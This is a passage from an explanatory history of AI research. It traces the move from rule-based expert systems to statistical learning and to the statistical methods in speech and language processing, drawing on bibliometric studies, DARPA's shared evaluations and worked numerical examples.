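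Conference counts also depend on which papers reviewers accept. Cardon and colleagues describe rejections at other conferences, but wherever reviewers dislike a method, its share of accepted papers lags behind its share of the research being done.

### Across the sciences to 2025

All these corpora stop by 2018. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) covers later years and is much larger, with 4,945,090 publications from 1990 to 2025, drawn from OpenAlex, an open index of research in every discipline. Méndez Isla and colleagues listed 255 techniques and general terms and kept every publication with at least one of them in its title or abstract.

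The number of these publications grew steadily until about 2015 and then rose sharply. In the 1990s they made up less than 2% of output in each of the four broad domains of science. Their share jumped in 2015, most of all in the physical sciences, which in OpenAlex include computer science and engineering.

The list is broad enough to include linear and logistic regression, standard statistical methods for relating an outcome to other variables. Logistic regression is the most common technique in the corpus, at 11% of publications, against 7% for "neural network" and 4% for "deep learning". The count therefore includes medical research from 1995 that used logistic regression to study risk factors for stroke, which the researcher probably didn't think of as machine learning. The list has no counterpart to the symbolic terms in *Neurons spike back*, so it cannot show the move away from hand-written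 rules.

The breadth is useful because it lets us compare neural networks with other techniques. Méndez Isla and colleagues find that both kinds of regression have lost ground since 2016, while deep learning has grown rapidly since 2015. They divide each publication equally among the techniques it names, so a paper that names logistic regression and deep learning counts as half a paper for each.

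They see two waves of growth. Between 2015 and 2021 the growth came from deep networks that researchers trained on their own data, mainly convolutional networks, a design suited to images. Those levelled off and declined after 2021. From 2022 the fastest growth was in mentions of large language models, GPT and ChatGPT, which researchers mostly use as finished products. The second wave also relies on neural networks, though a chart of convolutional networks alone could suggest that researchers were abandoning them.

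Méndez Isla and colleagues took more care over ambiguous words than the earlier studies. They excluded "neural network" in neuroscience and "GPT" in pharmacology, where it refers to a liver enzyme. They also warn that the figures for 2002 are unreliable because the index assigned a backlog of conference papers from the 1990s to that year. The bulk uploads to arXiv in 2013 distorted Hao's figures in the same way.

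Their date of 2015 for deep learning is a few years later than Hao's for neural networks. This is consistent with AI researchers taking up deep networks first and other scientists following, though the two counts use different terms and measures.

### The dates side by side

Only Hao's count gives a date for reinforcement learning. Cockburn and colleagues include it among their learning keywords, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count it as part of machine learning, so neither study can show when it grew. In the table, a dash means the study gives no date for that shift.

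| Study | Corpus | Measure | From symbolic methods to machine learning | Rise of neural networks | Rise of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao | 16,625 arXiv abstracts, 1993–2018 | Word frequency, and share of abstracts that mention a method | Late 1990s and early 2000s | Early 2010s, against other learning methods | The few years before 2018 |
| Cardon and colleagues | Web of Science: 65,522 symbolic and 106,278 neural publications | Ratio of cited work, 1935–2005 | Symbolic lead ends in the early 1990s | Mid-1990s, against symbolic methods only | – |
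| Cockburn and colleagues | 95,840 Web of Science publications, 1990–2015 | Publications per year in each field | Learning grows faster throughout, most clearly after 2009 | – | – |
| Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | All papers accepted at AAAI and IJCAI, 1997–2017 (total not stated) | Share of papers in each of 12 areas | Gradual, steepest in the 2010s | – | – |
| Méndez Isla and colleagues | 4,945,090 OpenAlex publications, 1990–2025 | Share of publications that name a technique | – | From 2015, across all sciences | – |

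## From expert systems to statistical learning, 1980s to 2000s

The published counts all show that symbolic methods declined in the 1990s, but they cannot show why. Most symbolic programs that companies bought in the 1980s were expert systems, and how they worked explains part of the decline.

### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

One of the most famous expert systems configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC built each VAX-11/780 computer to order from about 90 components, and orders often left out something the computer needed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the system, which added any missing components and worked out where every part should go. He described it in *R1* (1980), and it later became better known as XCON.

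R1 had 772 rules, each with conditions and actions. One rule applied when a certain type of disk drive had no controller and two suitable controllers had nothing attached. It assigned the drive to both controllers and recorded that each now supported one device. The program kept a list of facts about the current order. It repeatedly found the rules whose conditions matched those facts, applied one, and updated the list.

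Three much simpler rules (invented) show how this produces a chain of inference:

- A: If there is a disk drive but no controller, add a controller.
- B: If a controller has no slot and the cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.
- C: If a controller is in a slot and the drive has no cable, add a cable between them.

The order is for a disk drive and a cabinet with one free slot.

| Step | Facts that match a rule | Rule | New fact |
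|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A drive, no controller | A | The order has a controller |
| 2 | A controller without a slot, a free slot | B | The controller is in the slot |
| 3 | A controller in a slot, a drive without a cable | C | A cable joins them |
| 4 | None | – | The program stops |

None of the rules refers to another, but each creates the situation the next one needs. The chains were far longer on real orders. In a test on 50 orders in late 1979, R1 applied an average of 1,056 rules per order.

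MYCIN, a Stanford University program for diagnosing blood infections, worked backward through its rules. It started from a possible conclusion, such as a particular bacterium, and searched for rules that would establish it. It then checked whether the conditions of those rules held, and prompted the doctor for facts that it could not work out.

Both programs kept the rules separate from the inference engine, the part that applies them. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, that this separation let the Stanford researchers remove MYCIN's medical rules and reuse the remaining program, which they named EMYCIN, with rules from other fields. Software companies sold similar empty programs as "shells".

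### What the rules cost

Someone had to supply the rules for an expert system shell. McDermott spent five or six days learning how to configure a VAX and read two manuals repeatedly. After four months he had a program that could handle only the simplest orders. He spent another four months asking DEC's experts to find its mistakes, and the number of rules about VAX computers almost tripled. This was a fairly easy case, because DEC had already written down many of the constraints and its experts could see from a diagram whether the program was wrong.

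DEC then had to keep the rules up to date with its products. Wright (1993) calls this the most serious drawback of R1. DEC estimated that 40–50% of the program's product knowledge changed every year, and by some estimates the program grew to as many as 6,000 rules. If the changes were spread evenly over that many rules, staff would have had to revise 2,400 to 3,000 a year, or about ten every working day. A revision could also affect other rules. McDermott calculated that, on average, three different rules could directly follow any given one.

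By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems, according to Haigh. Even at an assumed $200,000 per person, they would have cost about $12 million a year, far less than the $40 million a year that DEC claimed to save, at a minimum, from XCON and a related system. Few other companies had a task on which rules could save so much.

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists brittleness among their main limitations, along with lack of common sense and inability to learn. R1 had descriptions of 420 components, so if an order included a new one, its rules had nothing to match, whereas a person would have looked the part up.

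Uncertainty was a further problem. R1 mostly avoided it, because at nearly every step its rules were enough to identify an acceptable next move. Doctors rarely have that luxury, so MYCIN's designers gave each rule a "certainty factor". If two rules supported the same diagnosis with factors of 0.6 and 0.5, MYCIN combined them like this:

$$0.6 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.8$$

The formula treats the two rules as separate pieces of evidence. But if one rule depends on a high temperature and the other on shivering, both symptoms may come from the same fever, and the formula would then count that fever twice.

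### The market collapses and the rules remain

Senator cites estimates that investment in expert systems reached about $1 billion in 1985. The following year's AAAI conference drew about 5,100 people and 110 exhibitors, according to Stone's *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* (1987). But several makers of expert system tools went out of business in 1987 and 1988, according to *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter.

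Some of them failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the rules. Companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research, but cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook these machines. The shells sold poorly because, as Senator points out, most of the cost of an expert system was in collecting the knowledge, which the shells did not contain. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had started a large AI programme in 1983, but it dropped the programme's flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research towards fast numerical machines.

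Customers were slower to give up on expert systems. Cutter Information Corp. described them as increasingly confident, with several hundred larger systems and several thousand smaller ones in use. It estimated that American sales of mid-priced tools rose from $23.5 million in 1988 to $30 million in 1989, and sales of mainframe tools from $11 million to $22 million. These figures are rough. They come from a trade newsletter whose publisher acknowledged a "less than scientific methodology" and tended to be optimistic. It had forecast sales of 7,000 mid-priced tools for 1989, but later estimated that vendors sold about 4,500.

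Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, provides better evidence of what happened to the systems themselves. He used a telephone survey to find out what had become of commercial systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992, about a third were thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. The newsletter and the survey can both be right, since a system working in 1989 could easily have gone out of use by 1992.

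Rule-based software also outlived the name "expert system". Haigh says in a second column, *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, that vendors sold the same basic idea as "business logic" in the 1990s and that rules were central to the new field of network security. Oracle and other companies built rule processing into their databases. According to the Software Memories blog post *AI memories*, a modern "rules engine" is essentially an expert system shell.

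The label "expert system" had never been precise. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted that even a payroll program contains knowledge of accounting and tax, so one might ask whether it is an expert system. With the label so vague, a company could keep using its rules but stop calling them AI, and a keyword count would then show a decline in symbolic methods even though the company still used them.

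### Attendance, titles and teaching

AI fared better in universities than in the market, where it collapsed. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that large numbers of established professors left for other areas. The Association for Computing Machinery's 1978 model curriculum had offered AI as an elective, but the 1991 version made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas for all computer science students. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for doctoral students and young researchers.

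Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999, according to Haigh. The year of the peak is uncertain because IJCAI met every other year and did not meet in 1986. The attendance charts in AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) fill such gaps with the average attendance at the meetings on either side, and a different method could put the peak in a different year.

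The field also lost fewer researchers than the fall in attendance after 1986 suggests. A conference with 110 exhibitors attracts salespeople and customers, who had little reason to come once the market shrank. When attendance recovered in the early 2010s, it was spread across about a dozen specialised conferences. IJCAI drew 3,015 people in 2019, well below AAAI's figure for 1986, while the machine learning conference NeurIPS expected 13,500.

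Senator's counts of paper titles are closer to the research itself. At AAAI, eight titles contained "expert" or "expert system" in 1980 and nine in 1982. He reports that expert systems no longer appeared in AAAI titles from 1989 to 1996. But the Innovative Applications of AI conference (IAAI), which accepted only systems already in use, began in 1989. Papers about working expert systems could now go there, so the absence of expert systems from AAAI titles does not prove that people had stopped building them.

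The IAAI titles show a later and less regular decline. The last column, calculated from Senator's counts, assumes that no title contained both words.

| Year | IAAI papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title | Share with either word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 40% |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 45% |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 | 57% |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 | 42% |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 | 69% |
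| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 | 31% |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 24% |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 28% |

A single year has too few papers to show much. Over the first five years, 53 of 108 titles (49%) had one of the two words, compared with 14 of 51 (27%) over the last three. The drop came about six years after the first vendors failed. Part of this delay comes from the method of counting, because a system in use in 1993 might have taken several years to build.

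Titles are also a crude guide to methods. Only four of the 23 papers that described applications at AAAI in 1982 had "expert" in the title. Researchers also held separate meetings on expert systems for some time. Liebowitz (1997), in *Worldwide Perspectives and Trends in Expert Systems*, counts nearly 800 papers from about 50 countries at the first three World Congresses on Expert Systems.

### From rules to probabilities

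Statistical learning took over gradually. The fashionable topic at AAAI in 1990 was case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up the most similar past case and adapts its solution. Developers therefore don't have to write general rules, but Senator notes that many applications only retrieved similar cases and did not adapt their solutions.

A more lasting replacement came from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* appeared in 1988. Pearl represented knowledge as a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables directly influence which others. A simple network might have two nodes, "infection" and "fever", with an arrow from the first to the second. It needs three numbers (invented here): 1% of patients have the infection, 90% of those with it run a fever, and 5% of those without it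 do too.

The network can predict the effect from the cause. The chance that a patient has a fever is

$$0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05 = 0.0585$$

It can also reason back from a fever to the infection, using Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{infection} \mid \text{fever}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.0585} \approx 0.15$$

The same three numbers can be used for both purposes, but a rule such as "if there is a fever, suspect the infection" works in only one direction.

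The larger advantage appears when a fever has a second possible cause. Suppose that 10% of patients have just had a vaccination, whether or not they are infected. Among patients without the infection, 32% of the vaccinated have a fever and 2% of the rest do, which averages out to the same 5%. Infected patients still have a fever 90% of the time. If a feverish patient turns out to have been vaccinated, the chance of infection becomes

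$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.32} \approx 0.03$$

The vaccination accounts for the fever, so infection becomes less likely. If the patient has not been vaccinated, the chance of infection rises to 31%. A rule writer would have to foresee each alternative cause and write an exception for it.

The missing arrows keep the number of probabilities manageable. Thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion possible combinations, each of which could need its own probability. If no variable has more than three arrows pointing to it, a Bayesian network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 probabilities.

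Pearl's Bayesian networks changed how a program handled uncertainty, but an expert could still supply all the knowledge, as in an expert system. According to Haigh, Pearl wanted people to define the relationships between variables so that a program could justify its answer by pointing to them. Researchers applied machine learning to these networks by estimating the probabilities from data, as the naive Bayes mail filter does, and later by also learning the arrows that connect the variables.

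Students learned these ideas from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which came out in 1995 and quickly became the standard undergraduate text. It covered logic and search but gave special attention to probability, and one of its 27 chapters was on neural networks. Elaine Rich's popular 1983 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, had dealt entirely with symbolic methods and dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Russell later wrote that leading researchers had adopted the probabilistic approach "within just a few years" of Pearl's work. He was not a neutral observer, since his own book had helped to define modern AI as probabilistic.

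### Shared data and support vector machines

Learning methods were also easier to compare. In 1987 David Aha and fellow graduate students at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), set up an online archive of datasets, now the UCI Machine Learning Repository. One well-known dataset gives four measurements for each of 150 iris flowers from three species. Anyone could train a program on some of the flowers, test it on the rest and compare its error rate with those of other people's programs. Testing R1 had taken much more work, because a team of six experts spent one to two hours on each of the 50 orders.

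Many of the archive's early datasets were small, which suited the support vector machine, a method that Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues at Bell Labs developed in the first half of the 1990s. Suppose two ordinary messages contain 1 and 2 exclamation marks and two junk messages contain 5 and 7. Any cut-off between 2 and 5 separates them. The artificial neuron described earlier stops correcting its weights as soon as it classifies every example correctly, so its cut-off depends on the order of the examples. A support vector machine finds the cut-off with the widest gap on both sides.

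It sets the same targets as the neuron, a sum of at least 1 for junk and at most −1 for ordinary mail. With one input *x*, a weight *w* and a constant *b*, the sum is *wx* + *b*. Of all the values that meet the targets, the method chooses those with the smallest weight, because the distance between the two targets is 2/*w*. The nearest messages, at 2 and 5, decide the answer:

$$2w + b = -1, \qquad 5w + b = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \tfrac{2}{3}, \quad b = -\tfrac{7}{3}$$

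The sum is zero at *x* = 3.5, halfway between the two messages. These two messages are the "support vectors" that give the method its name. If the other junk message had 70 exclamation marks instead of 7, the cut-off would still be 3.5.

Often no single cut-off works. Suppose junk messages are either much shorter or much longer than average, with scores of −2 and 2, while ordinary ones score 0. Squaring the scores gives 4 for both kinds of junk and 0 for ordinary mail, so a cut-off of 2 separates them. A support vector machine can use a formula called a kernel to get the benefit of many extra inputs like these squared scores without calculating each one.

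The training problem for a support vector machine also has a single best solution, which standard methods reliably find. But a neural network with several layers can end up with different weights depending on where its training starts. This gave researchers with a few hundred examples and an ordinary computer a good reason to prefer the support vector machine.

### Whether symbolic AI failed or went out of fashion

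The argument that symbolic AI failed on its merits is that its rules took too much work to write. The best evidence for this is Cyc, a project Doug Lenat began in the 1980s to give a computer everyday knowledge. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 years of human effort, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc survived the bust, moved to a private company in 1994 and has grown to 30 million rules, so a sudden loss of funding cannot explain why it still has not done what Lenat hoped.

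The other account is that expert systems lost funding and popularity first, and the dates support it. Vendors were failing and DARPA was cutting back in 1987 and 1988, before Pearl's book could have had much influence and before support vector machines existed. Statistical learning therefore did not drive expert systems out of the market. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the McDermott who wrote R1) had already warned that inflated expectations could end in a backlash, which he said some people were calling an "AI winter". The slump was not worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

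At first sight, Gill's survey also supports this account. He concludes that most of the abandoned systems had not failed technically or economically. They were abandoned mainly because users did not accept them, developers left, companies struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it, or priorities changed.

But some of these management problems came from the rule-based method. When a developer left, the company lost someone who understood how thousands of rules worked together, and at DEC nearly half of the product knowledge needed changing every year. A statistical program needs upkeep too, but its owner can often retrain it on new examples, as Graham could with his mail filter.

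The loss of money and confidence better explains how suddenly the market fell than why researchers turned to probability instead of trying another way of writing rules. They turned to it mainly because rules had weaknesses and statistical methods had succeeded on problems such as speech recognition, where IBM had a working system by 1984. Rules remained in use in business software, where people decide the rules and the program only has to follow them, but did worst on problems where nobody could state the rules.

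## Speech and language research turns to statistics, 1970s to 2000s

People understand speech without being able to say how they do it, so no specialist could supply the rules for a speech recogniser. A group at IBM turned to statistics in the 1970s, before expert systems became popular, and its methods later spread to research on written language.

Few researchers expected this to work. *Fred Jelinek* (2010), Liberman's obituary of the group's leader, describes how statistics had fallen out of favor. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are not. He argued that any statistical model would rule out both, since probably nobody had ever said either. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, compared speech recognition in a published letter to schemes for "turning water into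 gasoline". He complained that researchers built elaborate systems and learned nothing definite from them. Most American companies and academics then kept to very limited speech problems or left the field.

### Turning sound into words

IBM had a commercial reason to continue its speech recognition research. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls that the company feared its customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition was expected to use a lot of it. He joined IBM in 1972 and soon took charge of the research.

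Jelinek was an information theorist, and his group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The recogniser receives a sound *A* and has to find the word sequence *W* that most probably produced it. By Bayes' theorem, *P(W|A)* equals *P(A|W)P(W)* divided by *P(A)*. The sound is the same whichever words the recogniser considers, so it can ignore *P(A)* and choose the *W* with the highest value of the rest:

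$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(W \mid A) = \arg\max_W P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first factor, *P(A|W)*, is the acoustic model, which gives the chance that those words would produce that sound. The second, *P(W)*, is the language model, which gives the chance that a speaker would say those words.

The group used hidden Markov models for the acoustic model. A hidden Markov model moves through a series of states. At each step it emits a symbol and then either stays in the same state or moves on, with fixed probabilities. IBM's recogniser converted each hundredth of a second of speech into one of 200 symbols. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser has only the symbols, not the states that produced them.

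Take the word "so", with invented probabilities and only two symbols, a hiss and a hum. The state for *s* emits a hiss 80% of the time, and the state for *o* emits one 10% of the time. After each symbol there is a 50% chance of moving on, and moving on from the *o* ends the word. If the recogniser receives hiss, hiss, hum, then either the *s* lasted for two symbols or the *o* did. The chance that "so" would produce this sound is the sum of the two cases:

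$$0.5^3 \times (0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9) + 0.5^3 \times (0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.072 + 0.009 = 0.081$$

A speaker who draws out the *o* produces more hums, and the same model accounts for this by staying longer in its second state, so no one has to write separate rules for fast and slow speech. The group estimated the probabilities from recordings and modelled a sentence by joining the models of its words end to end.

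The language model was harder to build. At first the group had people read sentences from a small artificial grammar, which fixed every *P(W)* in advance. Around 1978 it moved on to real office correspondence. Stan Petrick, a linguist who had worked with the group, had promised to "just make a little grammar" of English, but never did. The group instead estimated the chance of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences, or trigrams, in a large body of text. Machine-readable text was scarce before the web. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, the biggest source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had digitized while defending itself against antitrust actions.

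Many perfectly good trigrams never occur even in that much text, and a count of zero would make the recogniser reject any sentence that contained one. The group therefore mixed the trigram frequency with the frequencies of shorter sequences. Suppose "sell ice cream" never occurs in the text, but "cream" follows 20% of all uses of "ice" and makes up 0.1% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (all invented), the estimate is

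$$P(\text{cream} \mid \text{sell, ice}) = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.001 \approx 0.06$$

This technique, called smoothing, also answers part of Chomsky's objection, because a sentence nobody has said before no longer has a probability of zero. Telling his two sentences apart takes a better model, but Liberman notes that later work showed statistical models could do it.

Suppose someone says "we sell ice cream", but the sound fits "I scream" slightly better than "ice cream". Both candidates begin with "we sell", so only the last two words matter. The numbers are again invented, and real acoustic probabilities are far smaller.

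| Last two words | *P(A\|W)* | *P(W)* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice cream | 0.0004 | 0.002 × 0.06 = 0.00012 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| I scream | 0.0006 | 0.0001 × 0.00003 = 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |

"Ice cream" wins by a factor of about 27,000, although the program has no information about what ice cream is or who sells it.

The group's recogniser, Tangora, had a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Speakers had to pause after every word, and the group trained the acoustic model separately for each speaker. Jelinek says the group kept a promise to reach nearly real-time performance by 1984, but Haigh says a mainframe needed a whole night to process each sentence.

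### Translation and parsing

In 1987 the group began to apply the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence *F*, the program looks for the English sentence *E* with the highest value of

$$P(F \mid E)\,P(E)$$

The French for "I am hungry" is "J'ai faim", literally "I have hunger". A model that matches words one by one may score the literal version higher, but *P(E)* is much higher for "I am hungry", because English speakers say it far more often. The language model thus corrects the translation, as it does the transcription in speech recognition.

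The training data came from the Canadian parliament, which published its proceedings in English and French. With enough pairs of matching sentences, a program can estimate without a dictionary which English words tend to correspond to the French word "faim".

The group sent its first results to the 1988 meeting of COLING, a conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer recommended rejection, saying that "the crude force of computers is not science". The organisers seem to have overruled the reviewer, since the conference papers include one on statistical translation by Peter Brown and others from IBM.

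Parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, needed a different kind of data. In a classic pair of sentences that Haigh cites, "flies" is a verb in "Time flies like an arrow" and a noun in "Fruit flies like a banana", and rules struggle to tell which is which. A statistical parser learns from a treebank, a collection of sentences whose structure people have already marked. IBM commissioned one from the University of Lancaster in 1987. Jelinek wanted quantity more than quality, and he preferred ordinary native speakers to linguists as annotators because he expected their mistakes to cancel out. The work led to a parser called SPATTER, which combined statistics with decision trees. According to Haigh, statistical parsing entered the mainstream in about 1992.

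By Jelinek's own account, his group wanted a treebank because it was dissatisfied with trigrams and felt sure that grammar would improve them. It also tried adding parts of speech to its language model, but this did not help. His account is less hostile to linguists than his reported joke that his system improved every time he fired one. People still supplied knowledge of language, but they marked examples for a program to generalise from instead of writing rules.

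### DARPA's shared tests

Results from different speech laboratories were hard to compare in the 1970s. DARPA, then called ARPA, began a speech programme in 1971, and most of its teams used stored templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek thought the programme's best recogniser was Dragon, which used hidden Markov models, but he was not a neutral judge, since IBM, his employer, later hired Dragon's designers. IBM and ARPA also used different test sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a recogniser must choose between at each point. It was about 7 for IBM's artificial grammar and 2 for ARPA's, so the same error rate would have meant a better recogniser at IBM.

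When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, it removed this problem with the common task method. DARPA chose the task and gave all the groups the same training material. Each group then ran its program on the same recordings, which none had used before. To rank the groups, a computer scored the results by a formula fixed in advance, such as the percentage of words transcribed correctly. The UCI archive also let researchers share data, but DARPA added a contest with money at stake.

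The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reports that a hidden Markov model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University, to everyone's surprise. The margin was small enough that it could have been luck. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system decisively.

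Many researchers disliked the tests, and some told DARPA they felt they were back in kindergarten. But Liberman lists several advantages. The tests gave newcomers a well-defined problem and the data to work on it. Funders could see steady progress in the scores long before anyone had a product to sell, and many small improvements added up over the decades. The tests also addressed Pierce's complaint, because a team that scored badly could not hide this behind an impressive demonstration. DARPA extended the method to translation, summarisation and text retrieval.

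### Whether the scores found the best method or favored it

Koch and Peterson, who write as sociologists of science, argue that these tests reorganised the whole field. Before the tests, AI researchers had no accepted way to settle disputes. According to one account of DARPA in the 1980s, managers lacked the expertise to judge the work they funded and relied on how nervous the speaker was and the mood of the room. The common task replaced this with a single criterion, predictive accuracy. Explanation, simplicity and agreement with a theory of the mind counted for less.

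The second half of their argument concerns deep learning. They say that through the 1990s and 2000s, several families of learning methods were about equally accurate, so researchers could still choose among them on other grounds. Journals also published learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples and so make it easy to see which methods need little data. Then graphics chips and very large datasets let researchers make neural networks more accurate simply by enlarging them, as the 2012 ImageNet contest showed. Because the field mostly rewarded accuracy, the safest way to publish was to make a small improvement to the leading method, and other approaches received less attention.

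Their evidence includes archival documents and 45 interviews, including some with government officials who introduced the tests and researchers who took part. They also counted papers on five approaches among 90,000 publications from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level.

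The interviews are good evidence of what DARPA intended and how researchers reacted. The count is weaker support. It begins five years after the 1988 contest, so it cannot show the move from rules to statistics. For the later period, it shows that other methods lost share, but not that researchers abandoned them. It also lacks a comparison with a field that grew without shared scores, so it cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of cheaper computing and more data.

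An obvious reply is that the tests only revealed which methods were already better. The order of events in speech research supports this. IBM had adopted statistics by the mid-1970s and had a working recogniser by 1984, before DARPA held a contest. The 1987 result surprised the participants, which suggests that the test did more than confirm what they already believed. By the end of the 1990s, dictation software built on the same approach was also usable on home computers, and its users had no interest in DARPA's scores.

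The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson makes a similar point about neural networks in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He says that there was a stigma around deep learning, and that researchers changed their minds only after it achieved striking results on a benchmark they broadly understood.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a test score is a fair estimate of a program's accuracy on new cases if the test data are independent of the program, are independent samples from the same source as the new cases, and are numerous enough. Using the score to claim progress on a whole problem requires further assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of benchmark culture, cites research in which the choice of test set often affected a method's ranking more than the method itself did.

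The reply is therefore convincing for speech, where statistical methods won repeatedly and then worked outside the laboratory, but it is less complete for what followed. A test can show that one method is more accurate, but not that accuracy should outweigh everything else, or how well a neglected method would have done with as much money and attention. The format also favored statistical methods, because shared training data are more useful to a program that learns than to a person writing rules. Liberman says that DARPA's method followed the way Jelinek's group already worked.

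### Two counts of the ACL Anthology

Researchers can use the ACL Anthology, an online archive run by the Association for Computational Linguistics, to check how far DARPA's tests changed research on language. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), analysed about 12,500 of its papers with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers. One group, which they labelled "probabilistic models", included "model", "probability" and "corpus". They charted each topic's estimated share of the text year by year from 1978 to 2006.

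Research on probabilistic models began to grow around 1988. Research on semantics, the meaning of words and sentences, fell sharply between 1978 and 2001 and then levelled off. Hall and colleagues examined the ten papers from 1988 that most strongly matched the probabilistic and classification topics. Six were about speech or by authors who had already published on speech, including Brown's group at IBM. This suggests that speech researchers brought statistics into the study of text.

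The date of 1988 is approximate because Hall and colleagues smoothed their curves. The words behind the probabilistic topic also include "table", "figure" and "test", which suit almost any paper with an experiment. Speech papers in the collection spiked from 1989 to 1994, the years of a DARPA workshop whose proceedings are in the Anthology. Some of the apparent change in computational linguistics after 1988 may therefore come from speech researchers whose papers entered the same archive.

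Checking this requires following people as well as words. Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, did so with about 13,000 papers by some 11,000 authors. They dropped the sparse years before 1980 and compared which topics shared authors in each year up to 2008. The results fell into four periods:

| Years | Main pattern |
|---|---|
| 1980–1988 | Language understanding, grammar and dialogue |
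| 1989–1994 | Government-funded evaluations and speech |
| 1995–2001 | Authors moving between topics, with no stable pattern |
| 2002–2008 | Many topics that share statistical methods |

The second period includes two series of government-sponsored evaluations, one of programs that extracted facts about events from written messages and one of programs that answered spoken questions about airline flights. Authors came to these topics from older ones and later moved to probabilistic methods.

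Anderson and colleagues also measured how many authors stayed. They compared each three-year period with the next and divided the number of authors who published in both by the number who published in either. If 100 people published in each period and 50 published in both, the figure would be 50/150, or 33%. The figure jumped during the evaluations and dropped afterwards, but stayed above its earlier level.

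Many of the newcomers left the association's conferences after the evaluations ended. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first published there in 1989, 25 were speech researchers, and 16 of those never published there again once the evaluations were over. The other nine mostly turned to written language. Anderson and colleagues call the effect of the evaluations transformative, but retention jumped partly because researchers could attend the Message Understanding Conferences only if they took part in the test, and because DARPA strongly encouraged the people it funded to come to its workshops.

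Both studies fit a more modest version of Koch and Peterson's argument. The rise of probabilistic papers had begun by 1988, before the main run of language evaluations, and Jelinek's group had been teaching its methods in courses since 1980. The evaluations introduced more people to those methods and gave them a reason to keep using them. Bob Moore, a language researcher, recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that when he first heard Jelinek speak in 1984, he was sure the approach could not be useful. He gradually came to appreciate it after meeting Jelinek at DARPA and association events from about 1989.

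### Church's complaint about the new consensus

Kenneth Church changed his mind too, and later worried that the field had gone too far. As a student at MIT in the late 1970s, he turned down Liberman's suggestion that he add probabilities to his grammar. He quoted one of his professors, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." By 1988 he was at AT&T and had written one of the papers that Hall and colleagues single out as influential.

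In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) describes the change as a swing from rationalism, which relies on rules and theory, to empiricism, which relies on data. Church had helped to make room for data, but he now thought "we may have been too successful", because little room was left for anything else. He also asked what students trained in the new methods would do once researchers had solved the easy problems.

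The limits of trigram models suggest why linguistic knowledge might matter again. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb has to agree with "keys". A trigram model predicts the word after "old cabinet" from those two words alone, and they point to "is". Looking back five words would fix this sentence, but a speaker can always put more words between the subject and the verb. A grammar that identifies the subject can handle any distance between them. The same problem arises in translation when two languages put their verbs in different places.

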